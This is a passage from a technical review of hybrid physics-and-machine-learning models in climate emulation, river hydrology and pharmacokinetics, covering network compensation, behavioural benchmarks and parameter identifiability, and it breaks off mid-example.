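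The physics-based reference models have known errors. Between 1981 and 2014, their upper tropical troposphere warmed almost twice as much as ERA5's. Baxter, Rucker and their team did 37 runs with a version of NeuralGCM trained on data to 2017, and its warming there was closer to ERA5's. The version trained under the intercomparison's rules warmed more, like the physics-based models. It would have scored higher on a test of agreement with those models, even though it was further from ERA5. ERA5 is uncertain too, because its tropical air became drier before about 1993, a change that other reconstructions don't show and that may be an artefact.

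Agreement among the AI models is a poor guide to how reliable they will be in a future climate, since they all learned from ERA5. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, left out the two diffusion models and measured how much the rest disagreed about monthly land temperature. The variance between models was 0.73 K², against 2.18 K² for a physics-based group. Baxter, Rucker and their team found a wide spread among AI models, but they measured slow trends, whereas monthly temperatures mostly follow the seasons, which every AI model had learned from the same data. With the sea 2 K warmer, the AI models' variance rose to 1.42 K², because their agreement had come largely from the shared record.

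Some parts of the response are easier to judge than others. Theory, observations and physics-based models all indicate that land warms more than the sea, so a model that cools the continents is almost certainly wrong. There is no comparable agreement on exactly how far a jet stream should move.

Another approach is to train an emulator on a physics-based model's simulations of several climates, where the correct output is known because the physics-based model computed it. Baxter, Rucker and their team cite work in which an emulator trained this way, with carbon dioxide varied independently of the date, divided warming between its causes more plausibly. However, the emulator also reproduces the physics-based model's errors. Zhang found that one physics-based model had between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold, and that the emulator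 trained on it reproduced the excess. The same type of emulator trained on ERA5 had roughly the right number.

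## River-flow models: whether the physical structure does the explaining

River models are small enough that researchers can replace the mechanistic part of a hybrid with a deliberately wrong one, retrain the model, and see whether its predictions get worse. They can repeat this on hundreds of rivers with decades of daily measurements. When hydrologists tried it, hybrids with the wrong equations predicted nearly as well as hybrids with the right ones.

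### Linked stores with daily parameters

Hydrologists use the name "conceptual model" for a mechanistic model that represents a catchment, the land draining to one point on a river, as a few linked stores of water. HBV, which dates from the 1970s, has stores for snow, soil water, and shallow and deep groundwater. Rain and melting snow enter the soil, and the fraction that passes through to the groundwater is

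$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $S$ is the water in the soil, $S_{\max}$ is the most it can hold and $\beta$ sets the shape of the curve. If the soil holds 150 mm out of a possible 300 mm and $\beta = 2$, a quarter passes through, so 20 mm of rain adds 15 mm to the soil and 5 mm to the groundwater. The shallow groundwater drains to the river quickly. The deep groundwater drains slowly and supplies the baseflow, which keeps the river running in dry weather. A modeller normally fits one value of each parameter to the river's record.

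In the hybrid version, a network gives the stores new parameter values each day, and the stores compute the river flow. The network is usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the weather data one day at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each day to the next. An LSTM used alone outputs the flow directly. The network's role in the hybrid is the narrowest one from the water-store example, where it supplied only the rate $k$, except that the rate can now change daily.

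Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models*, argued for this design using HBV and 671 American catchments. They scored models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The hybrid's median score was 0.715, against 0.72 for an LSTM alone. With a different weather dataset, the scores were 0.732 and 0.748.

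The hybrid also outputs quantities it was never trained on, such as soil water, baseflow and evaporation. Feng and colleagues compared two of these with outside estimates. The hybrid's baseflow share had a correlation of 0.75 across catchments with values derived from river records, and its evaporation had a median correlation of 0.85 over time with a satellite product. Neither check is very demanding, because the baseflow estimates come from the same kind of record the model was trained to match, and HBV with fixed parameters already reached 0.79 for evaporation.

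Researchers now base scientific findings on these internal quantities. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, ran a successor called δHBV2 for the whole world. They reported that the share of rain that evaporates and the share of river flow that comes from groundwater shifted by up to about 20 per cent in 20 years. For large rivers with little human influence, none of which was in the training data, the model reproduced trends in the share of rain that becomes runoff much better than established global models did. This supports the finding about evaporation, since rain that doesn't run off mostly evaporates in the long term. Gauges can't confirm the groundwater share because they measure only the total flow, so that finding depends on whether the model's deep store behaves like real groundwater.

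### One network, three structures

In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested how much the stores contribute. They joined the same LSTM design to three structures and used it to set each structure's parameters daily. They trained the models on data from 669 catchments in Great Britain from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on data from 1998 to 2008.

The plausible structure was a slightly altered HBV. The simplest was a single store with two parameters, one for drainage and one that scales evaporation. The third was deliberately implausible. It sent rain first into the slow baseflow store, then into a faster one, then into the soil, and from there to the river. The table gives median scores, and the last column compares each hybrid's soil water with ERA5-Land, the land component of the ERA5 reconstruction.

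| Structure | Flow score with fixed parameters | Flow score with the network | Soil-water correlation with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Implausible | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.90, using a trained probe |

With fixed parameters, the structures scored in the order a hydrologist would rank them. Adding the network removed most of the differences and put the single store slightly ahead of the plausible model. Even the implausible hybrid beat the fixed-parameter version of the plausible model in 60 per cent of catchments. The results were similar in 60 catchments with little human influence, so dams and water withdrawals don't explain this. Comparing these hybrids by flow score alone would therefore show almost nothing about which structure was right.

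The structure did have one visible effect. The plausible hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, compared with three for the LSTM alone, and 37 of those 44 were also the worst catchments for the plausible model without a network. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect that faulty rainfall or evaporation data are the cause. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that reads low, but a model that conserves water has to use the recorded rainfall. Poor performance in those catchments might alert a checker to bad data that the LSTM would hide.

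The soil-water correlations are weak evidence that a hybrid's structure is right, because the plausible hybrid scored 0.86 and the implausible one, whose soil store is in the wrong place, scored 0.85. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues took the 0.86 as a sign that the network operates a well-built structure consistently, and the plausible hybrid's soil store also closely followed that of the same model without a network. But rain fills any store and evaporation empties it, so almost any structure gets the timing roughly right. Correlation also ignores amounts, so a store that always held twice as much water would score the same.

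Purely neural models can also provide estimates of soil water. Other hydrologists had trained a probe, a small extra model that converts an LSTM's internal memory into an estimate of soil moisture, and it reached 0.90 in the same catchments and period. A probe needs some soil-moisture data for training and the hybrid needs none, so hybrids keep an advantage for quantities that nobody has measured, although nobody can check those estimates.

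### How a network gets round a structure

The single store is the simplest example of compensation. Suppose it holds $S = 100$ mm of water and drains at the rate $Q = kS$. To produce a flow of 2 mm today, the network only has to output $k = 0.02$. If a storm then raises the store to 120 mm and the river is about to carry 18 mm, the network can match that flow by outputting $k = 0.15$. With the right $k$, the model can produce any flow, provided that the store contains enough water and $k$ stays within its permitted range.

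The network doesn't receive today's gauge reading, so it must first estimate the flow from past weather, as an LSTM does on its own. It then sets $k$ so that the store releases that flow. Water still balances, because the store can't release rain that never fell, but the network can also scale evaporation by a factor of 0 to 1.5, which changes how much water is left for the river. With fixed parameters, $k$ would describe how the catchment drains, but here it is whatever number converts the store's contents into the predicted flow.

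In a perfect conceptual model the parameters would stay constant, so their movement over time suggests how much the network is compensating. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues plotted the parameters for two catchments. In one, the soil parameters rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones, which a hydrologist could defend as a real seasonal change in how the land sheds water. In the other, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly. The network had improved the score much more in that catchment, from 0.73 to 0.90, and the researchers attribute the fluctuations to the network compensating for processes missing from the structure. An outsider can make the same plot for any hybrid of this kind without further measurements.

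A slow seasonal pattern is harder to interpret, because it may be real or may stand in for something missing from the model. Feng and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell over the winter, which increased runoff. They suggest that the fall represented an effect of deep groundwater on runoff that HBV leaves out, or possibly the growth of vegetation. Both are sensible, but we can't tell from the curve for $\beta$ which is right.

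### Measuring how much the network compensates

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, tried to put a number on compensation. They reasoned that a network with nothing to correct should be nearly inactive, and measured the activity of the LSTM's hidden state by its entropy,

$$H = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the hidden state over the test period. For a single number spread evenly over a range of width $w$, this works out as $H = \log w$. The entropy is 0 for a width of 1, about −2.3 for a width of 0.1, and minus infinity for a number that never changes. The real hidden state has 64 numbers, so the researchers estimated their joint entropy from how close each day's state lies to its nearest neighbours.

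The baseline is an LSTM alone. If adding a physical structure to it lowers the entropy, the structure presumably accounts for part of the prediction. If the entropy rises, the LSTM is correcting the structure as well as predicting the flow.

They first tried the measure on artificial river data generated by a known one-store model. When they gave the network the correct structure, it recovered the true parameter values and kept them almost constant. With a wrong outflow rule, or two stores instead of one, the fit was nearly as good, but the parameters kept varying and the entropy was higher than for the LSTM alone. In another test, the structure was correct except for an unnecessary threshold, and training set the threshold to zero. So compensation isn't inevitable, since the network didn't override the structure when the structure was correct and the data had no noise.

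Real catchments gave a very different result. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of 671 British catchments, and the plausible hybrid had the lowest in only eight. The median entropy was −151 for the LSTM, −128 for the implausible hybrid, −113 for the plausible one and −111 for the single store. Oddly, the implausible structure apparently needed less correction than the plausible one.

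The researchers found out why by examining one catchment in detail. The network kept the soil's capacity almost equal to the water already in it, so any new water overflowed at once, and it held the baseflow store nearly level. The three stores in the wrong order were, in effect, one store with a delay. In the same catchment, the hybrid with the plausible structure also left its baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through its fast store. The predicted flow showed no sign of this. Treating the model's baseflow as a finding about the catchment would have been a mistake because of how the model routed the water.

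These plots are more convincing than the entropy ranking. As Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge, low entropy can mean either that the network kept to a structure or that it could easily reshape that structure. Their comparison also assumes that the models predict equally well, which isn't true across the full set of catchments. Entropy also depends on scale. If all 64 numbers varied half as widely and the weights applied to them doubled, the predictions would be the same, but the entropy would fall by $64\log 2$, or about 44, which is more than the largest gap between the medians (40). An LSTM can't rescale itself that freely, and the ranking was correct on the artificial data, but gaps of this size don't prove much on their own.

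### Testing behaviour with HydroTuring

Another way to check a river model is to ignore its interior and test how it responds. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 37 such tests, of which 24 concern conservation of mass, seven energy and six momentum. To show why flow scores aren't enough, they fitted a model with a hidden loss of 15 per cent of its water. Its flow score was still 0.93, against 0.97 for a model that loses none.

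For each probe, the software generates weather from a random seed, runs the model in a sealed container and checks the output against limits that the model can't read. About half the probes change something in a case and compare the runs. One adds a 120 mm storm on a single day and requires that runoff afterwards is never lower than in the run without the storm. The benchmark's developers tested the probes on models that obey the physics exactly, which had to pass, and on models with a known defect, which had to fail. One of the defective models computes its storage as whatever makes the budget balance. It passes the balance check but fails a separate check because its storage leaves the physically possible range.

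Li and colleagues ran 32 models. Three were exact references, which passed every probe that applied to them. The 22 mechanistic models passed 76 per cent of the probes on which they could be scored, and the seven AI-based models passed 74 per cent. Six of the seven AI-based models contain explicit water stores, which makes them hybrids, so the 74 per cent mostly reflects hybrids rather than purely learned models. The six hybrids passed 93 of 122 probes, or 76 per cent, and the only purely learned model, an LSTM for flood forecasting, passed five of 11. The sample is very small, since five of the six hybrids are the same network saved at different stages of training.

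The other hybrid is δHBV2, on which Ji and colleagues based their global findings. Several probes give a direct comparison with the LSTM:

| Change | Requirement | δHBV2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to 10 times bigger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | Pass | Fail: 7% |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changes in the right direction, by enough | Pass | Fail: right direction, too small |
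| Same weather in hourly and daily steps | Runoff differs by at most 10% of the rain | Fail: 12.1% | Fail: 73.8% |
| Snow falls as rain | Runoff differs by at most 5% of the rain | Fail: 34.8% | Fail: 8.4% |
| 120 mm storm added | Runoff never lower afterwards | Fail: 0.28 mm a day lower | Fail: 0.18 mm a day lower |
| Catchment area rescaled | Water depths unchanged | Fail | Pass |

The hybrid passed the probes for extreme rain and warming, which matter most for predicting conditions outside the record. This is decent evidence that its stores are of some use. But it did worse than the LSTM when snow fell as rain, and in one control run it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. It also failed the area probe because of the water in its river channel, a quantity the LSTM doesn't output, so the LSTM could not have failed in the same way.

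That last case is typical. Li and colleagues couldn't score the LSTM on 26 of the 37 probes, mostly because it doesn't output evaporation, storage or heat. Across all the models, they left 49 per cent of the model-probe combinations unscored, mainly because outputs were missing. An outsider has more chances to prove a hybrid wrong if it reports its water stores, which makes it easier to verify even when it fails.

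Conservation of water is the clearest guarantee that hybrids offer, but it separated the models least. Every model with enough reported data to be tested passed the long-term water balance test. The five saved stages of the hybrid network closed the balance to within 0.001 per cent, yet each failed between two and six other probes. In a stage from late in training, which failed six probes, doubling a storm's size increased runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. A much earlier stage failed two. Both stages had the same equations, so training determined how physically the rest of the model behaved.

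Mechanistic models failed in similar ways. In one, HYPE, the soil reached 363 mm of water in a profile with room for 320 mm. Most models failed the probe that withdraws water for irrigation, and 20 of the 27 models scored on it showed no response. Many of them probably cannot represent withdrawals, so their failure reflects a missing feature more than a violation of physical law.

The LSTM's failures need similar caution because the model ran on an invented catchment with average attributes, and Li and colleagues admit that they can't always tell a violation of physics from a reaction to unfamiliar inputs. The software that connects a model to the benchmark can also affect the results. In an early run of the HBV hybrid, one reasonable choice for a missing catchment attribute changed two verdicts.

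### Fewer moving parameters and simpler structures

Feng and colleagues warned in 2022 that if every parameter varied daily, the hybrid "may revert to being an LSTM variant", and they let only two vary. Their version of HBV scored 0.715 with two varying parameters and 0.694 with none, while the original equations with fixed parameters scored 0.628. A user who wants parameters with a stable meaning could therefore rule out daily variation, with a drop of only about 0.02 in the score.

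Restricting the network works less well when the structure is poor. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues repeated their British experiment with only $\beta$ free to vary in the plausible model. Accuracy was only slightly better than with fixed parameters, and entropy was higher than when all parameters could vary. They interpret this as the network using one parameter to correct the whole model. Restricting the network therefore limits how much error it can mask, but the free parameter may absorb all of that error and lose its meaning.

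Fixed parameters can absorb errors as well. *Beware of Complexity Bias* (Janssen and Yang, 2026) uses HBV, with 15 fixed parameters and no network. On 401 American catchments, HBV fitted its calibration data better than an LSTM predicted new data, but HBV's own predictions on new data were much worse than its calibration fit. Janssen and Yang argue that some parameter values make the model more flexible than others do. For example, several adjustable numbers in HBV's snow equations matter only when there is snow. Calibration can therefore favour a higher temperature threshold for snow, because more days with snow give the model more ways to fit noise. In tests on artificial data with known parameters, this bias distorted the estimates. Janssen and Yang propose a penalty on the extra flexibility, which improved predictions on new data. The same precaution makes sense for hybrids, because the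 network adds far more flexibility than a snow threshold does.

Simpler structures would leave fewer internal quantities to check, and they often predict just as well. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) fitted models with one to five stores, built from learned units that conserve water, to 513 American catchments. They also fitted LSTMs of matching size. On a skill score where 1 is perfect, the median was 0.83 with one store, 0.89 with two and 0.90 with five. They chose the test days to resemble the training days, so the results show how much structure is needed to reproduce familiar conditions but are weaker evidence about a changed climate.

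Wang and Gupta also compared two ways of arranging the same units, one with set pathways, such as snowmelt passing through the soil, and the other a freer network. The best arrangement had the same number of stores under both approaches in about 75 per cent of catchments, but the same specific architecture in only 34 per cent. A modeller can therefore use a river record to estimate roughly how much memory a model needs, but cannot reliably tell from it what the stores are or how water moves between them. The choice between model families also depended on the scoring rule, with the LSTM performing best in 312 catchments under one rule and in 350 under another.

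A small structure doesn't prevent compensation either. The single-store hybrid in Britain was the simplest of the three and had the highest entropy. In Wang and Gupta's models, two stores whose outflow rules could also depend on each other's levels did better than five separate ones. The outflow from the "snow" store then partly reflects the state of the soil, even though no water moves between the two, which makes the "snow" label less reliable.

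### Measurements that could expose a wrong store

The most direct remedy is to compare the stores with separate measurements, such as snow surveys, soil sensors and groundwater wells. Wang and Gupta trained their snow units on snow data first, then adjusted the combined models to match river flow. They caution that the units may no longer represent snow and soil after this adjustment. A store that matched measurements early in training therefore has to be checked again in the finished model, or trained on both those measurements and river flow throughout.

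The measurement must also be one that a wrong structure would fail. The British soil-water comparison wasn't, and the researchers could tell only because they had built an implausible model to compare with. Other developers could do the same with little extra work by scoring a deliberately wrong structure alongside their own and reporting both scores. Comparing amounts as well as timing would make the test harder to pass by accident.

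Developers who care only about river flow have little incentive to fit their models to other measurements as well. Janssen and Yang cite five studies that fitted conceptual models to snow cover or soil moisture as well as to flow, and in all of them predictions of new flow stayed about the same or got worse. A flood forecaster can reasonably skip the extra fitting for that reason, but a study whose findings concern groundwater or evaporation should not.

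## Drug and disease models: separating the mechanism from the learned term

Pharmacologists model the body much as hydrologists model a catchment. They divide it into a few linked compartments, such as the blood and the tissues, and write equations for how a drug moves between them and leaves. The simplest model has one compartment:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC,$$

where $C$ is the drug's concentration in the blood and $k$ is its elimination rate. The concentration halves every $\ln 2/k$ hours, and doctors use this half-life to decide how far apart to space the doses.

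Larger models also estimate quantities that doctors usually can't measure. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Chemotherapy Pharmacokinetics* (2026) points out that compartment models are used in cancer treatment both to summarise blood samples and to infer the drug's concentration in the tumour, where it acts but where doctors generally can't take samples. That inference depends on the parameters meaning what the modeller thinks they mean.

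Quantitative systems pharmacology extends the approach from the drug to the disease, with equations for the organs, hormones or cells involved. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, for example, tracks glucose and insulin with more than 30 variables. It still misses important behaviour in real patients, partly because it leaves out processes that exercise triggers, according to *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024).

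Gaps like this are the usual reason for adding a learned term, which turns the model into a universal differential equation. For the one-compartment model, that gives

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC + f(C),$$

where $f$ is the learned function. It might represent a second route out of the body that the modeller doesn't know how to describe.

### One curve, two half-lives

Suppose the blood samples show the concentration falling at a rate of 0.3 per hour. A hybrid with $k = 0.3$ and $f(C) = 0$ fits them perfectly, and so does one with $k = 0.1$ and $f(C) = -0.2C$. Both reduce to $dC/dt = -0.3C$, so they predict the same curve after any dose, and no number of blood samples can distinguish them.

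Anyone who calculates the half-life from $k$ alone will get 2.3 hours from the first hybrid and 6.9 from the second. The concentration halves every 2.3 hours in both, because $k$ and $f$ together determine how fast it falls. A doctor who trusted the 6.9-hour figure would expect 30 per cent of the drug to remain after 12 hours, but less than 3 per cent would.

*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) proves that in any single equation that adds an unknown function to a known formula with an unknown parameter, the data determine only the sum of the two. The function can compensate for any value of the parameter. Fitting such a hybrid is therefore equivalent to fitting a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network supplies the whole rate of change. Including a pharmacological term such as $-kC$,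 with $k$ unknown, adds no information.

A common remedy is to keep the learned term as small as possible. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) explains that a flexible network can fit the data on its own and leave the scientific equation unused, so Yin and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the network's output. The network then fits only what the equation cannot. In the half-life example, this penalty gives $f = 0$ and $k = 0.3$.

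That is correct if the drug leaves the body by only one route. But suppose the kidneys clear it at 0.1 per hour and the liver at 0.2, and the modeller meant $k$ to describe the kidneys. Then the second hybrid was the true one, and the penalty ruled it out. Predictions for similar patients are no worse, but for a patient whose kidneys have failed, the modeller would set $k$ to zero and predict that the drug never leaves, although the liver would still halve the concentration every 3.5 hours.

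The penalty can also lead to a learned term that matches no real process. Suppose the liver removes drug at the rate $2C/(10 + C)$, which levels off at high concentrations because liver enzymes have limited capacity, while the kidneys still remove $0.1C$. Many pairs of $k$ and $f$ fit this perfectly for concentrations between 0 and 10. The pair with the smallest mean square of $f$ has $k \approx 0.22$, and its $f$ is positive above a concentration of about 7, which would mean the liver adds drug to the blood if $f$ is read as the liver's effect.

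Other ways of protecting the mechanism depend on similar preferences. Zou and colleagues trained the mechanistic part of one of their diabetes hybrids first, froze it, and then trained a correction on the remaining errors. In the half-life example, this procedure gives $k = 0.3$ again.

Takeishi's own method is for hybrids with more complicated structures, where it is unclear how to measure the size of the learned part. At each training step, it shifts the network's weights in the direction that most increases the error, then adjusts the model to do well even after the shift. This favours mechanistic parameters that leave the network an easy task, one that doesn't need finely tuned weights. Takeishi acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed in every problem. In the half-life example, the easiest task is to return zero, so the method would presumably favour $k = 0.3$ too.

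New measurements are a better remedy than a preference for small or simple functions. If the kidneys excrete the drug unchanged, whatever $k$ removes ends up in the urine. That should be a third of the dose if $k = 0.1$ and all of it if $k = 0.3$, so collecting a patient's urine for a day or so would settle the value of $k$. This fits the mathematics, because Loman and colleagues could extend their proof to systems of several equations only by assuming that the ambiguous parameter appears in just one of them. An equation for the urine would also contain $k$, which would break that assumption.

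### What the data could determine

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited measurements would leave only one possible value for it. It is practically identifiable if the limited, noisy measurements available narrow it to a useful range. In the half-life example, $k$ isn't structurally identifiable from blood samples, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't determine its value.

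Hybrids also need functional identifiability, meaning that the data determine the learned curve. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, argue that this is the right property to ask about in the network, and that trying to identify its weights is uninformative. In a network with one unit, for example, the functions $2\tanh(3C)$ and $-2\tanh(-3C)$ have different weights but are equal for every $C$. In larger networks, swapping two units also changes the weights but not the curve. The data can therefore determine the curve completely without determining the weights, and only the curve has a scientific meaning.

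Their central proof concerns a molecule that promotes its own production. It has an amount $X$, an unknown production rate $A(X)$ and a decay rate $d$:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = A(X) - dX.$$

As in the half-life problem, changing the decay rate to $d^*$ and adding $(d^* - d)X$ to the production rate leaves the equation unchanged. Loman and Baker work out which extra knowledge would resolve this. If production must level off at large $X$, only one pair of decay rate and production function is possible, because adding a sloping line to a curve that levels off gives one that doesn't. If production can't fall as $X$ rises, then $d^*$ can't be lower than the true value, but it can still be higher. Ruling out negative production is an even weaker constraint.

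The first of these arguments would recover $k = 0.1$ in the liver example, since the liver's contribution levels off and the kidneys' doesn't. But it relies on behavior at very large concentrations, and real data cover a limited range. Loman and Baker note that the data constrain a fitted network mainly within the observed range. To see the liver's contribution level off properly, a researcher would need concentrations well above 10, which might be toxic.

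With several linked equations, the answer depends on which variable somebody measures. Loman and colleagues studied two substances that promote each other:

$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = f(X_2) - cX_1, \qquad \frac{dX_2}{dt} = X_1 - dX_2.$$

If only $X_2$ is available, they eliminate $X_1$ by differentiating the second equation and substituting the first, which leaves

$$\frac{d^2X_2}{dt^2} = -(c + d)\frac{dX_2}{dt} + f(X_2) - cd\,X_2.$$

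Measurements of $X_2$ determine $c + d$ and the combination $f(X_2) - cd\,X_2$, but not $c$, $d$ and $f$ separately. In the simulation, the true decay rates were $c = 0.8$ and $d = 0.3$. Rates of 0.5 and 0.6 have the same sum, and adding $0.06X_2$ to $f$ offsets the change in their product. Measuring $X_1$ instead makes $c$, $d$ and $f$ identifiable, provided that $f$ is not a straight line and is invertible over short stretches. When the researchers fitted networks to artificial data, the 25 best fits all recovered the true function from $X_1$ but varied widely when they used $X_2$. Knowing the starting amounts of both substances would also have made $c$, $d$ and $f$ identifiable.

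Basic knowledge of the system is sometimes enough to separate the mechanism from the learned term. In a model of predators and prey, the learned interaction must be zero when either species is absent, so it can't absorb the prey's own growth rate. Loman and colleagues show that everything is then identifiable if both species are counted. A pharmacologist could use the same idea for a drug that one enzyme breaks down. The learned term should be zero in patients who lack the enzyme, so their blood samples would let the pharmacologist determine $k$.

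Structural identifiability does not guarantee that noisy data will determine a model well. Loman and Baker tested practical identifiability on artificial data, using small networks with at most 12 hidden units. They fitted each curve 100 to 200 times from different starting points and used the spread of the results to judge how well the data determined it. In a structurally identifiable version of the two-substance model, noisy measurements of one substance left both the decay rate and the learned function poorly determined. Measuring both substances made the two estimates much tighter, even with more noise.

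Replacing a formula with a network often did less harm than one might expect. In one model, the decay rate remained well determined even with two formulas replaced at once. In a model of an insect population, however, using a learned death rate for larvae made the parameter estimate, the recovered function and the predictions of unmeasured egg numbers much worse.

Restricting the curve that the network could learn helped a lot. One test used a chain of four molecules, each of which suppresses production of the next, with measurements of only the last. A model with a network whose output had to decrease and stay between the correct upper and lower limits determined the decay rate almost as well as a model with the exact formula. A model with an unrestricted network did far worse. Modellers rarely know the limits so precisely, but they often know that a curve should only rise or only fall.

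### Narrow intervals around a wrong value

A narrow confidence interval can still miss the true value. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which infections did not rise in proportion to the number of infected people, then fitted a standard model in which they did. The model matched the infection data closely and gave a narrow interval for the recovery rate, but the interval was centred on the wrong value. The model also predicted too large an outbreak. A hybrid with a learned infection rate gave an interval that was consistent with the true value and only negligibly wider than the one from a model given the correct formula.

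The bias in this test was fairly small, but the result is a good argument for hybrids. A purely mechanistic model has no $f$ that could be confused with $k$, so its parameters look more trustworthy than they may be. The hybrid's wider interval sometimes reflects the real uncertainty more accurately.

In *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of estimating uncertainty in hybrid models, using ten artificial datasets. The first was to train an ensemble of hybrids from different starting points, discard those that fit significantly worse than the best, and treat the spread of the rest as the uncertainty. The other two estimate a probability distribution over all the parameters, one by sampling from it and the other by fitting a simpler distribution to it. They assumed, as people usually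 do, that the form of the model introduces no bias, but warn that they can't guarantee this.

Methods that protect the mechanism can also make an ensemble's estimates look more certain than they are. If every member trains with a penalty on $f$, the penalty will make them all produce $k = 0.3$. Loman and Baker added no such penalty because they wanted to see as many of the possible functions as they could. They add that even close agreement between estimates doesn't prove identifiability, since the network or the training method may be unable to reach other functions that fit.

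Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, use parameter uncertainty to choose the size of the network. They write the network as an explicit formula inside the equation, calculate a confidence interval for every parameter, including the weights, and rank candidate networks by fit, size and the width of those intervals. They tested this on an oscillator with two variables, one governed by a known equation and the other by a network with 33 parameters. With data from one experiment, the widest interval was 881 per cent of the parameter's value. Splitting the same amount of data between two experiments with different starting points reduced it to 278 per cent. Deleting weights that were both close to zero and poorly determined, then refitting the rest, reduced it to 84 per cent.

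Part of the last improvement follows automatically from deleting weights that had wide intervals. The gain from the second experiment is more informative because it came from more varied data, rather than from more data or a different model.

This approach is compatible with the view that weights are the wrong target, provided that only narrow intervals are treated as informative. When every weight has a narrow interval, nearby weights that give a different curve must fit worse, so the data have constrained the curve at least locally. Wide intervals are ambiguous, because the weights may be trading off against each other without changing the curve. Small networks also seem to be useful apart from this check. In a purely learned version of the oscillator, a network with 32 parameters had errors of about 4 per cent from a new starting point, compared with 12 to 14 per cent for a conventional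 network with 1,362.

### Predicting the effect of a new dose

Identifiability matters most when a doctor changes the treatment. Tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney, has a narrow safe range, and patients clear it at very different rates. Doctors take two or three blood samples, estimate the patient's total exposure (the area under the concentration curve between doses), and adjust the dose. To estimate exposure, they usually start with a compartment model fitted to many earlier patients and use Bayesian estimation to adapt it to the new patient's samples.

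Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026), in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, compared this tool with neural models that contain no drug equations. They simulated patients whose true exposure was known at two different doses, with 100 patients for training and 1,100 for testing. Each model received three samples taken at the current dose and had to predict exposure both at that dose and at a new one. In the simulation, elimination was saturable, like the liver's in the earlier example, so doubling the dose more than doubled the exposure. The table gives median errors in per cent:

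| Model | Current dose | New dose |
|---|---|---|
| Compartment model, saturable elimination (correct) | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| Compartment model, linear elimination (wrong) | 8.7 | 29.5 |
| Earlier neural model, trained on single visits | 11.9 | 60.4 |
| Same neural model, trained on pairs of visits | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| New neural model, trained on pairs of visits | 10.0 | 13.2 |

At the current dose, the correct and incorrect compartment models were almost equally accurate. At the new dose, the correct model was more accurate than the neural networks trained on 100 patients, but the incorrect model had three times the error of the correct one and more than twice the error of the new neural model.

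The earlier neural model failed because each patient's samples already indicated how high the exposure was, so it could fit every visit without learning the effect of the dose. Its predicted response to a change of dose was about four times too weak. Training on pairs of visits in which the same patient received two different doses fixed most of this. The pairs could also have shown that the compartment model was wrong, since saturable elimination came out clearly ahead in a standard statistical comparison on the same training patients. In both cases, changing the dose provided the extra information, much as the second experiment did for the oscillator.

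Maurel and colleagues borrowed from compartment models in one of their networks, where a dose adds to a set of numbers that represent the drug and cannot alter another set that represents the patient's body. They trained it on simulated patients who had received 400 or 800 mg and tested it on a dose of 1,200 mg. Its error was 7.5 per cent, against 91 per cent for an earlier neural model in which the dose could affect everything. A compartment model with the correct equations was still more accurate overall, with an average error of 2.6 per cent on a set of new dosing schedules, compared with 10.9 per cent for the network.

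The neural models' advantage in real patients is smaller. In 72 transplant recipients from an independent group, a basic neural model had an error of 10.45 per cent at the current dose, against 11.58 per cent for the Bayesian tool used in clinics. Maurel and colleagues also report lower errors than Bayesian estimation at the next visit, in 32 recipients. In real records, unlike data with randomly assigned doses, patients who clear the drug quickly get higher doses from their doctors, so a model can learn the doctors' habits and mistake them for the effect of the dose.

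In *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics*, Xu, Ruan and Jiang (2026) reviewed purely learned and hybrid drug models and found only modest improvements over well-tuned standard models under familiar conditions. For the antipsychotic olanzapine, a purely learned network trained on 1,527 samples from 523 patients had 5 per cent less error than a standard population model. They judge that mechanistic constraints consistently improve extrapolation and identifiability, though some of the evidence comes from simulated patients. None of the studies they compared reported confidence intervals. They excluded a study of the antibiotic vancomycin from the comparison because its near-perfect score came from testing a decision-tree method on curves simulated with the same population model that had generated its training data.

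### Ranking treatments after exercise

Exercise can push blood glucose dangerously low in people with type 1 diabetes. A model that could compare the effects of a snack and a change in insulin would be useful, but these effects are difficult to separate in the records because people usually take insulin when they eat.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up system,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + x_1 - x_2,$$

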